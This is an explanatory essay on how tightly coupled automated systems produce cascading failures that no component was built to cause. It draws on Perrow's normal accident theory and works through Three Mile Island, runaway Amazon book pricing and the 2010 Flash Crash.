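# Tightly coupled automated systems and unpredictable cascading failures

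## Automated systems that act on one another

Automated systems are machines and programs that carry out tasks without a person choosing each step. Many now act on one another. Trading programs respond to prices that other trading programs have just set, protective devices on a power grid respond to currents that other devices have just redirected, and cloud services answer requests from other cloud services. Engineers, sociologists and regulators study such arrangements because they can produce an outcome that nobody chose even when every part follows its rule. Such failures may spread faster than any person can step in, and they can surprise even people who know each part well.

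In a fairly harmless case from the summer of 2024, Waymo began parking its driverless taxis in a lot beside an apartment building in San Francisco. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes a safety rule that made each car sound its horn when another vehicle reversed towards it. On a street, the rule helps to avoid collisions. In the lot, the reversing vehicles were other Waymos, with no driver inside to hear the warning. One neighbour told the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) that the horns woke him in the middle of the night for two weeks. Waymo's engineers changed the software at least twice, but the honking continued, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*.

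Two components are enough for this sort of trouble. The Trivial File Transfer Protocol is a simple set of rules for copying a file between computers. The sender transmits one numbered packet of data and waits for the receiver to acknowledge it before sending the next. If an expected message does not arrive in time, the waiting side repeats its own last message. *TCP/IP Illustrated* is a textbook on Internet protocols, and the University of Bath's *Notes on "TCP/IP Illustrated"* trace what one late packet can do under the original rules:

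1. The sender transmits packet 10, which runs late on the network.
2. The receiver has waited too long, so it acknowledges packet 9 a second time, to prompt a new copy of packet 10.
3. The late packet 10 arrives, and the receiver acknowledges it.
4. The sender now has two acknowledgements. It answers the repeated one for packet 9 with another copy of packet 10, and the one for packet 10 with packet 11.
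5. The receiver acknowledges both packets, each acknowledgement draws another packet, and from here on everything crosses the network twice.

Programmers named this bug the Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome, after Goethe's poem about an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot stop it, chops it in half and then has two brooms fetching water. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome*, a copy of part of an Internet standard, places the bug in the protocol's specification, so a programmer could implement the rules perfectly and still get it. The file arrives intact if the transfer finishes, but the extra traffic may slow the transfer until it times out. *TFTP Revision 2* (Sollins, 1992) credits Noel Chiappa with the revision that fixed the rules so that the sender no longer answers a repeated acknowledgement.

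### Systems, faults and feedback

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to settle the vocabulary engineers use for such cases. They define a system as an entity that interacts with other entities. It consists of components that interact with one another, and each component is itself a system. The division stops when further detail no longer matters. For example, a home heating system has a thermostat, a boiler and radiators as components, but someone studying the gas network would treat the whole house as one component.

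Whether a system appears stable can depend on where the analyst draws its boundary. London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000 and closed two days later, for two years, because it swayed when groups of people walked across it. Cliff and Northrop, in *The Global Financial Markets*, a review for the UK government, point out that the bridge on its own was stable. The instability belonged to the larger system of bridge and walkers, so an inspector who looked only at the bridge would have missed it.

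A failure occurs when a system stops delivering correct service, and a fault is its cause. For example, a thermostat reading five degrees too high is a fault, and the cold house that results is the failure. A latent fault, which Avižienis and colleagues call "dormant", is a defect that does no harm until particular conditions arise, such as a flat spare tyre before a puncture. They also count it as a failure when a system does exactly what its specification requires but the specification did not adequately describe the system's purpose. The honking cars and the doubled packets fit that description better than they fit the ordinary idea of a breakdown.

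A component's failure is a fault for any component that depends on it. In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo taxis stopped at the dead lights, a few of them in the middle of the intersection, and Fortune (2025) reported that other cars had to swerve around them. The failure spread from the electricity supply to the traffic signals, then to the taxis, and then to drivers who had no connection to Waymo.

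Chains like this one run in a single direction. Other interactions form a feedback loop, in which the effect of an action influences the next action. In negative feedback, the effect opposes the change. A thermostat switches the boiler on when the room cools and off when it warms, which keeps the temperature near the chosen level. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction, as when a microphone is beside its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a click, the amplifier strengthens it, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks it up again.

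A small turn of the volume knob can determine whether the sound in such a loop dies away or grows into a howl. If each trip round the loop multiplies the strength of the sound by a factor *g*, then after *n* trips the click has *gⁿ* times its original strength. With *g* at 0.9, it shrinks after 50 trips to about half of one per cent of its original strength, and nobody notices it. With *g* at 1.1, it grows about 117-fold. Sound crosses a metre in roughly three thousandths of a second, so 50 trips over that distance take about a seventh of a second, and the howl starts before anyone can reach the knob.

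Negative feedback steadies a component but does not guarantee a steady system. For example, a room might have a heater that switches on below 22 degrees and an air conditioner that switches on above 20. Between those temperatures both run, each counteracting the other, possibly indefinitely. Neither device is faulty, and the first sign of the problem is likely to be a high electricity bill.

### The machinery of a market

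Financial markets provide some of the best-documented cases of interacting programs. For each share, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of unmatched offers to buy and sell. Traders fill the book with limit orders, which set the worst price they will accept. *Bid Price/Ask Price*, published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, defines the bid as the highest price a buyer will pay at a given moment and the ask as the lowest price at which a seller will sell. The difference between them is the spread. A market maker is a firm that keeps both a bid and an ask on offer and hopes to earn the spread. By buying shares that others want to sell, it takes on the risk of holding them and cushions short-lived imbalances between buyers and sellers.

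Liquidity is the ease with which a trader can buy or sell without moving the price much. A market order trades immediately at the best available price, which can change as the order is filled. In an example from the SEC's *Understanding Order Types*, an investor orders 1,000 shares when the price is $3.00, gets 500 at that price, and pays more for the rest because the cheaper offers have run out. The next offer might be a cent higher in a liquid market, but in an illiquid one it might be a dollar higher, or there might be no other offers.

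A stop order is an instruction to trade only once the price reaches a level the investor has chosen, called the stop price. Shareholders use stop orders to limit their losses if the price falls. Once the stop price is reached, the stop order becomes a market order, which executes at whatever price is available in the order book. The SEC therefore warns that investors are not guaranteed the stop price.

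Suppose buyers have bid for 100 shares at each of five prices: $10.00, $9.90, $9.80, $9.70 and $9.60. Three shareholders have each left a stop order to sell 100 shares, with stop prices of $9.90, $9.80 and $9.70. The exchange triggers stop orders based on the price of the last sale. Somebody now sells 200 shares at market.

| Sale of 100 shares | Price | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the original order | $10.00 | Nothing |
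| Second half of the original order | $9.90 | The stop order at $9.90 |
| Stop order at $9.90 | $9.80 | The stop order at $9.80 |
| Stop order at $9.80 | $9.70 | The stop order at $9.70 |
| Stop order at $9.70 | $9.60 | Nothing; no bids remain |

The stop orders drive the price down to $9.60 and leave no bids in the book, whereas without them the last sale would have been at $9.90 and three bids would remain. Each owner wanted protection from a fall but sold ten cents below the chosen price, and every sale except the last triggered the next. This is positive feedback. The *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, has an entry for stop orders that trigger further stop orders, with a warning that this can cause very large price moves where no safety mechanism exists.

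The industry association FIA defines a futures contract as a standardized agreement to trade a set quantity of an asset at a price fixed today, with delivery and payment on a later date. Investors can use futures to bet on, or insure against, a move in a whole stock index. Index futures and the shares in the index trade in different places, but their prices stay close because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell whichever is more expensive. A sudden fall in one market can spread to the other within moments.

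Programs now do much of this work. High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading in which programs place and cancel orders within fractions of a second and hold what they buy only briefly, sometimes for a few seconds or less, according to Cliff and Northrop. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* notes that the term has no precise legal definition, so estimates of how much trading is HFT depend on the definition used. Many HFT firms act roughly as market makers, but they can withdraw their bids and asks as quickly as they posted them.

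### Wiener's warning

People worried that machines might outrun their operators before any of these systems existed. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener helped design an anti-aircraft gun. Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* recounts how this work led Wiener and his colleagues to develop a science of feedback systems, which Wiener named cybernetics.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but warned that a machine can finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it did so. Human criticism of the machine therefore "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared the operator to a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall. An off switch does not solve the problem, because the operator also has to know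 when to use it. Wiener's analogy was a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand because he receives no signal about his body's position.

Even a slow automated system can cause this kind of harm if its effects build up faster than its owner learns of them. In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener added that similar problems arise whenever two controllers with very different time scales act together, whichever is faster, so his warning also applies to machines acting on one another. Learning of a problem promptly is not always enough to stop it. Waymo's neighbours noticed the horns immediately, but the honking continued even after two software updates.

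Wiener wrote mainly about a designer and a single creation. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), argued instead that people lose control by coming to depend on technology, even if no machine has a will of its own. The blogger aelkus, in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, considers this the bleaker of the two views because it leaves no opponent to outwit.

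Two other authors looked for the trouble in the systems themselves. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), held that accidents are essentially inevitable where components are closely linked and interact in complex ways. Cliff and Northrop apply this idea to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. In the 2014 essay *Everything Is Broken*, the journalist Quinn Norton argued that ordinary software is so bad because it is so complex and because it communicates with other programs on the same computer or on others.

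### Explaining, foreseeing and preventing

Discussions of these failures often conflate why they happen, whether anyone can foresee them, and whether anyone can prevent them, but answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The file-transfer bug, for example, can be fully explained in five steps, yet the flaw got into the written rules and stayed there until somebody revised them.

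People can also foresee a kind of failure without knowing when it will happen. The CFTC's glossary describes the chain of stop orders, but that description doesn't show when the next one will start. Cliff and Northrop give two reasons why the behaviour of a whole market is hard to predict. Its components change, since some are people and some are programs that learn, and even perfect knowledge of every component might not reveal what they will do together. Cliff and Northrop still want governments to build large simulations of the markets, to estimate how likely various outcomes are rather than to forecast prices.

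Safeguards can sometimes prevent a cascading failure without anyone forecasting it. Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* describes an exchange that temporarily stops matching orders when a chain of stop orders pushes the price outside a set range. The exchange does not need to know who sold first, or why. A circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts or slows activity when a limit is crossed, works on the same principle across a whole market. The CFTC traces the financial use of the term to a January 1988 report on the market break of the previous October. Avižienis and colleagues would class such devices as fault tolerance, which means avoiding failure while faults are still present. They distinguish this from forecasting faults and from preventing them. A spare tyre is another example of fault tolerance. The driver does not need to know which tyre will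 fail, or when, but someone must check that the spare is inflated.

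## Tight coupling and interactive complexity

Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article that sums up his 1984 book, traces his theory to the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, where much of a reactor's core melted. While many people blamed the operators, Perrow asked what sort of plant lets a few small faults add up to a melted core. His answer involved two properties: interactive complexity, which affects whether people can foresee or even follow how a system's parts affect one another, and tight coupling, which affects how long they have to act before trouble in one part reaches the next.

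### The marks of tight coupling

Perrow took the term from mechanics, where it means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", in the words that *when accidents are normal* quotes from his book. His encyclopedia article lists the marks of a tightly coupled system:

- Work in progress cannot wait. Molten steel has to reach the mould before it sets, whereas a half-built chair can stand in the workshop overnight.
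- The steps have to come in one order.
- Only one method leads to the result.
- Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack.
- The only buffers and backups are the ones that the designers put there. In a loosely coupled system, people may find one that nobody planned, as when a school with a broken boiler moves its classes to the church hall.
- Substitutes for supplies, equipment and staff are few, and again the designers must have provided them.

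Two systems can have the same number of connections but differ in how tightly they are coupled. Suppose two bakeries buy all their flour from the same mill, but one keeps two weeks' supply in a storeroom and the other takes a delivery every morning. If the mill stops for three days, only the second bakery has to close, though a diagram of who supplies whom would look the same for both. Keeping a storeroom costs money, and Naked Capitalism's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2015) attributes the loss of this sort of redundancy to the pursuit of efficiency.

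Perrow himself seems to have overestimated how tightly coupled the world is. Before 2000, many people feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail together at midnight and cause one another to fail. Some cash machines, credit card systems, power plants and traffic lights did fail, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. The episode is only moderate evidence for his conclusion, because programmers had spent years repairing the software and people were watching for trouble that night.

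### The marks of interactive complexity

In an interactively complex system, a component can affect others outside the normal production sequence, whether by design or not. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, compares a linear system to a single row of dominoes and a complex one to a windscreen hit by a stone, where the cracks branch in unpredictable directions. Each domino quickly knocks over the one after it, but anyone watching can tell which will fall next and why.

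Perrow lists eight marks of complexity, each with a linear counterpart. The examples here are mostly simpler than his.

| Complex system | Linear system | Example of the complex case |
|---|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts far apart | A leaking pipe drips onto the fuse box below |
| One part serves several others | Dedicated connections | One pump cools two machines |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems | A chemical plant heats one stage with waste heat from another |
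| Few substitutes | Easy substitutes | Only one grade of oil suits the engine |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | A microphone picks up its own loudspeaker |
| Controls that affect one another | Separate, single-purpose controls | A heater and an air conditioner run in the same room |
| Indirect information | Direct information | A light shows the position of a switch, not of the valve it controls |
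| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | Staff know each stage but cannot say why output drops in wet weather |

A part that serves several others can produce a common-cause failure, in which many components fail together because they share a fault or an input. If a pump that cools two machines breaks, both overheat, and an engineer may look for two separate faults.

A gauge with too short a range can leave operators with only indirect information. Understanding Society's *Sources of technology failure* (2023) describes the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, where an instrument on a tall column measured only the first ten feet of flammable liquid. The operators had no way of knowing that the liquid had risen past 80 feet and out of the top.

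### Perrow's grid

Perrow drew the two properties as the axes of a chart with four cells. A dam is linear and tightly coupled. If it starts to fail, the cause may be obvious, but nobody can hold the water back while they decide what to do. A university is complex and loosely coupled. A change to one course may have unexpected effects in another department, but a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. The post office is linear and loosely coupled, so the mail can wait when a sorting machine breaks. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, which Perrow thought made it most vulnerable to the kind of accident he wanted to explain.

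AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book for people who work on patient safety, makes a similar distinction within medicine. Many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals would also count as tightly coupled, because they run processes that have to finish within a certain time once started.

Systems can change position on the chart. Perrow regards the jet engine as more linear than the piston engine, and he thinks air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible. The axes have no units, though, so a system's place on the chart is a matter of judgement.

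### Three Mile Island, step by step

The reactor heated water under high pressure, which kept it from boiling. This water passed through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer kept the reactor's own water at the right pressure, and a relief valve on the tank could let some out. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, a 1981 article, supplies most of the details of what went wrong:

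1. A faulty valve let water into the equipment that purified the turbine's supply, and the pumps feeding the steam generators shut down. Perrow thinks this fault probably started the accident.
2. Emergency pumps came on, but somebody had closed two valves for a routine test and not reopened them, so the water could not get through. In this design, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes.
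3. With little to carry its heat away, the reactor's water grew hotter and the pressure rose. The relief valve opened, as it should, and then stuck open. Control rods stopped the nuclear reaction, but the core went on giving off heat while its water escaped.
4. The indicator in the control room showed the relief valve as closed. It registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position.
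5. The pressure in the core fell, and a safety system called high-pressure injection began pumping in more water.
6. The pressurizer appeared to be filling up, so the operators cut the injection to about half. The core lost its covering of water, and over half of it melted.

Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before. The fourth was in a newly installed safety device, presumably the indicator. He thinks the operators could easily have dealt with any one of these failures alone. The closed valves were the most blatant human error, but he does not consider them an important cause.

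The last step, cutting the injection, was understandable given what the operators could see. They had no gauge for the water level in the core, and the readings they did have suggested that there was enough. But steam forming in the core was pushing water into the pressurizer, so the pressurizer filled while the core emptied. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, which engineers call "going solid", because it can damage the plant. Cutting the injection was the standard way to prevent that.

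Other clues were available, but each had an innocent explanation. Readings from the drain pipe below the relief valve might have revealed the leak, but the valve had already been leaking for weeks. A sudden pressure spike looked like an instrument fault, and some instruments were in fact faulty at the time. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off, and at one point the computer's printout ran an hour and a half late. Perrow credits a newcomer, who arrived about two hours into the accident, with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

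The President's Commission named the operators' actions as the major cause of the accident. Consultants to the nuclear regulator blamed the equipment's design, the way it presented information, the emergency procedures and the training. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

The evidence on the decision to cut the injection favours Perrow and the consultants. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced the same kind of stuck valve and also cut the injection. The reactor escaped damage because it was running at about nine per cent of capacity and the operators soon found the cause. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, then proposed warning every plant with this equipment. His memo circulated within the company for months, partly because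 other experts there feared that leaving the injection on would make the pressurizer go solid. The company sent out the warning only after Three Mile Island. Perrow reports that another plant followed the new instructions a few months later, with dangerous results, and that the company then moved back towards the old ones.

### System accidents and component failures

A system accident happens when several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail in ways that the designers could have expected, and the harm follows known paths. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* distinguishes the two by whether the designers anticipated the interaction. The size and speed of the disaster don't affect the classification. When one part of a dam fails and makes the others fail, the result is a cascade, but Perrow still classes it as a component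 failure accident because people can understand the sequence.

He classifies few accidents as system accidents. He excludes the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, because in each case designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. He says component failure accidents are vastly more frequent.

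Three Mile Island, the founding example, fits the definition imperfectly. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, had anticipated the interaction and described it in a long memo, although the people in the control room had not anticipated it. The regulator received the memo in November 1977 and the manufacturer in April 1978, eleven months before the core melted. Perrow replies that the regulator received some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and that one document among so many looks like a warning only in hindsight. This explains well why nobody acted, but it is weaker support for the claim that the accident was unforeseeable. It suggests that "unanticipated" should mean unanticipated by the people who had to act.

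The definition also leaves out some cases that matter for automated systems. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Perrow concentrated on failures, but accidents can also happen when every component works as it should. On a strict reading of Perrow, for example, the honking driverless taxis involved no failures that could combine.

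### Central command or local discretion

Perrow saw a dilemma in running systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling calls for central command, because processes move fast along a fixed course and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But complexity calls for local discretion, since only the people closest to the equipment are likely to make sense of an odd combination of small faults. A dam can run on central command and a university on local discretion, but a nuclear plant needs both, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide them together. He found that managers of risky systems usually centralised too much, although he granted that an immediate central response had its advantages. Karl Weick, an organisational theorist whom Dulac and colleagues criticise, was more hopeful that a shared culture of reliability could combine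 central command with local discretion.

The instructions about injection show how hard it is to direct operators centrally. A rule has to reach the plant before the accident and suit whatever kind of leak occurs. Yet, as a member of the President's Commission remarked, operators must decide whether to cut the injection before they can know whether doing so is a mistake.

Loose coupling has drawbacks too. Each nuclear plant was tightly coupled internally but only loosely coupled to the rest of the industry, which is partly why the lesson of Davis-Besse never reached Three Mile Island. Connecting all the plants and laboratories would have spread the warning faster, but Perrow thought it would also have given everyone more signals than they could handle.

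Automation mostly resolves the dilemma in favour of central command. A programmer decides the response in advance, so the machine can act as fast as tight coupling requires, but nobody on the spot can adapt that response to an interaction the programmer did not foresee.

### Can anyone measure the two properties?

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that Perrow defined his concepts so poorly that nobody can be sure which systems the theory covers. He also argues that the theory applies to very few accidents and is wrong in some crucial respects. Sammarco reports that Hopkins also criticized the theory for offering no criteria for measuring complexity or coupling.

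Perrow's own writings give Hopkins some support. In his 1981 article, Perrow treats "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as synonyms. His later list of characteristics separates them but includes a shortage of substitutes under both. He also lists limited understanding as a characteristic of complexity, so training the staff could make a plant less complex without any change to its machinery.

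Air traffic control is a good test of Perrow's categories because experts have disagreed about how to classify it. Researchers who study what they call high reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents, offered US air traffic control and aircraft carriers as complex, tightly coupled systems that nonetheless stay safe. Dulac and colleagues answer that neither system is complex or tightly coupled by Perrow's definitions. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass between them, and keep planes far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. These reasons are fair because they concern the system's design, not its safety record. Without an agreed measure of coupling, however, a defender of Perrow's theory could dismiss any safe system as loosely coupled.

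Frederick Wolf, working with Eli Berniker and others, tried to measure the complexity of oil refineries. According to Sammarco, Wolf modelled a refinery as processing units joined by pipes, with nodes where the pipes and units meet and where staff monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. He used the numbers of units, pipes and nodes, along with knowledge of how refining works, to build an index of the maximum number of states the plant could be in.

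A plant with *n* control points, each of which can be in any of *k* conditions, has *kⁿ* possible states. Ten valves that are either open or closed allow 1,024 states (2¹⁰), and twenty allow more than a million. Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves. Nobody can rehearse every combination. Most are probably harmless, so the number of states is only a rough guide to the number of dangerous surprises.

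In a sample of 70 US refineries between 1993 and 1997, those that were both highly complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions (Wolf, 2002, *Normal accident theory validated*). Wolf also reports a relationship between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases (*p* = .01), and suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the chemistry. However, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which uses a sample of the same size and period, found a relationship between resources and releases after controlling for complexity and coupling. Resources may therefore affect releases for reasons that have little to do with coupling.

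This supports Perrow, but it does not isolate complexity as the cause. Understanding Society quotes Hopkins on a study of US refineries in which the largest and most complex plants were also the oldest. Age and size could also explain the releases, since old pipes leak and large plants have more pipes. A count of releases also mixes system accidents with ordinary component failures, which Perrow considers far more common. Sammarco adds that the index works only for refineries and that Wolf tested it against a narrow range of accidents. Perrow, however, thought the work measured his two concepts effectively.

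Sammarco tried to measure software complexity using diagrams that show which variables in a program depend on which others. One of his measures counts the independent paths through a diagram. A simple chain has one, while his example of four interlinked variables has five. He then had 32 people operate a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting system, with half starting on each. They found the complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use, and five of his 15 measures correlated with their ratings. The experiment shows that people notice this kind of complexity, but it involved no accidents, and a lighting system is very different from a reactor.

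### Classifying an automated stock market

Perrow named global financial markets as a possible recent addition to the list of risky systems. In the Nautilus article *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, risk consultant Chris Clearfield and philosopher of science James Owen Weatherall go further and call modern markets both interactively complex and tightly coupled, like a nuclear plant. By Perrow's criteria, markets fit one of these properties better than the other. The table lists substitutes only once, although Perrow counts them under both properties.

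| Mark | In an automated stock market | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Programs react within fractions of a second, but an exchange can halt trading | Tight, except during a halt |
| Sequence | The exchange matches orders by fixed rules, but traders act in any order | Disputable |
| Method | A seller can wait, split the order or sell futures instead | Mostly loose |
| Slack | Waiting bids absorb sales until market makers withdraw them | Changes from minute to minute |
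| Buffers | Designers provide circuit breakers, and bargain hunters may turn up unplanned | Disputable |
| Substitutes | Any buyer will do, if there is one | Disputable |
| Closeness | Orders meet in one book, but physical distance matters little to the harm they do | Hardly applies |
| Shared parts | Many programs read the same prices and rely on similar models | Complex |
| Connected subsystems | Traders tie the prices of shares and index futures together | Complex |
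| Feedback | Stop orders trigger further stop orders | Complex |
| Interacting controls | Firms run their own safety checks alongside those of the exchange | Complex |
| Information | A price shows that somebody sold, but not why | Complex |
| Understanding | Firms keep their trading algorithms secret | Complex |

The case for complexity is strong, but the case for tight coupling depends more on which argument one accepts. Clearfield and Weatherall cite the speed of trading, which is a good reason because problems can develop faster than operators can respond. They also cite the similar inputs and assumptions in traders' models, but on Perrow's list shared parts like these are a mark of complexity rather than tight coupling. Two programs can sell at the same moment because they read the same price, without being linked to each other.

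How tightly coupled a market is depends on the timescale. Within a second, the trading programs and the order book are tightly coupled, because no person can step in and a withdrawn bid may have no replacement. Over a day, the coupling is looser, because people can look for bargains, telephone one another or stop trading. After the 2010 Flash Crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares whose prices moved drastically, which Nautilus describes as a way to reduce tight coupling. The pauses give people time to act, but they do not remove the hidden algorithms or the links between markets.

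Berniker (2012), in *Complex Systems Failure*, gives a reason to be cautious about comparing markets with reactors. Both can fail in similar ways, but their uncertainties differ because technical systems obey natural laws and financial systems obey social and behavioural ones. At a given pressure, the water in a reactor boils at the same temperature whatever the operators believe. A market maker, however, may withdraw a bid because it expects others to withdraw theirs, so the slack in a market can disappear while all the machinery is working.

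## Failures that no component was built to produce

Perrow's system accident requires failures, so it doesn't quite cover a market in which bids disappear while all the machinery works. A broader term, "unintended joint failure", refers to a harmful outcome that arises from how components interact, that none of them would produce in its usual surroundings, and that nobody intended.

Failures that no component was built to produce differ from both bugs and attacks. A bug in one component would still cause harm if an engineer replaced every other part of the system with an ordinary, well-behaved one. The runaway orders that cost the trading firm Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in 2012 came mostly from a bug of this sort. In an attack, somebody wants the harm or something that requires it.

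Bad human decisions are harder to separate from joint failures, because people chose all the rules. A fair test is whether the person could have foreseen the harm from what they knew about their own component. Someone who sets a heater to 40 degrees has made a bad decision. If one flatmate sets the heater to 22 and another separately sets the air conditioner to 20, both decisions are reasonable, but the machines will work against each other. Most real cases involve both bad decisions and joint failure, so people often disagree about how much each contributed.

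### A book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011) writes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he thought this was a joke until he reloaded the page the next day and found both prices near $2.8 million.

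He kept watching and worked out the two rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its only rival for new copies, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. The same arithmetic applies to a microphone beside its own loudspeaker, with *g* at about 1.27.

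Nobody seems to have recorded the loop's starting price, but $100 is a plausible guess. Reaching the peak from there would take ln(23,698,655.93 ÷ 100) ÷ ln(1.2684) ≈ 52 rounds.

| Rounds | Price, starting from $100 |
|---|---|
| 10 | $1,078 |
| 20 | $11,600 |
| 30 | $125,000 |
| 40 | $1.35 million |
| 50 | $14.6 million |
| 52 | $23.4 million |

The climb takes less than two months at one round a day, and for the first few weeks the price might look like that of a rare book.

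*Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011) reports that the price peaked on 18 April, when profnath noticed it. The next day profnath charged $106.23, and bordeebook soon charged $134.97, still 1.27059 times as much. If both sellers had kept their old pricing rules and stopped checking their prices, the price would have returned to its peak after about 51 more rounds.

Profnath's rule is easy to understand, since a seller with a copy to sell may want to slightly undercut the competition. Bordeebook's rule is odder because it kept the seller's price higher than profnath's. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy a copy elsewhere if anyone ordered one, so it needed a margin to cover the purchase.

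Either rule would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price. If bordeebook had added 0.1 per cent instead of 27 per cent, each round would have multiplied the price by 0.9993, and a $100 price would have fallen to about $96 after 52 rounds. The runaway increase depended on the product of the two sellers' multipliers, which neither seller had chosen.

Still, neither program capped the price, and a cap in either one would have stopped the climb. A strict engineer could call the missing cap a bug in both programs. So a component may have been able to prevent a failure even when none was built to produce it.

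### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

The staffs of two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, wrote the official account of the crash of 6 May 2010, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves took no view on it. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary. The account focuses on two products that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The E-mini is a futures contract that was worth about $55,000 that afternoon, and SPY is a fund whose shares trade on the stock market.

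Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index was already down about 1.5 per cent by 2 p.m. that day, with investors worried about Greece's finances, the British election and a coming report on jobs. By 2:30, the bids in the E-mini's order book had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall in price. The regulators did not name the company, but Nautilus identifies it as Waddell & Reed, of Overland Park, Kansas. The company used a program set to target sales equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

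| Time (Eastern) | Events |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. HFT firms, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs, who trade on price gaps between markets, buy the contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | HFT firms have built up about 3,300 contracts and now sell about 2,000. The E-mini falls about 3% in four minutes. Arbitrageurs buy the cheap futures and sell SPY or shares, so SPY falls about 3% too. |
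| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | HFT firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The E-mini falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | Waiting bids are below 1% of their morning level. The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover. Bids for many individual shares are disappearing. |
| 2:51 | The program finishes, having sold into a rising market for over five minutes. |
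| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

The program could sell faster without any new buyers because it set its pace by trading volume, which included contracts that HFT firms passed among themselves. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts every minute, so the program starts by selling 900. Each of those 900 changes hands *h* times, counting the program's own sale, before somebody buys it to keep. The volume in that minute is 10,000 + 900*h*, and the program next sells 9 per cent of that.

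| Times each contract changes hands | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,569 |
| 15 | 900 | 2,115 | 3,755 | 5,970 |

Each minute's extra selling is 0.09*h* times the previous minute's, where *h* is the number of times each contract changes hands. Sales level off if *h* is below about 11 and keep growing if it is higher. Other trading is 10,000 contracts in every row, so the program sells more only because traders are still reselling the contracts it sold earlier.

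The real value of *h* is unknown, and the example leaves out everyone else who was selling in a hurry. But for 14 seconds HFT firms traded roughly 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings, so much of the volume clearly came from contracts being passed back and forth. The program's designers had treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling, but it was as indirect a sign as the relief valve's indicator at Three Mile Island.

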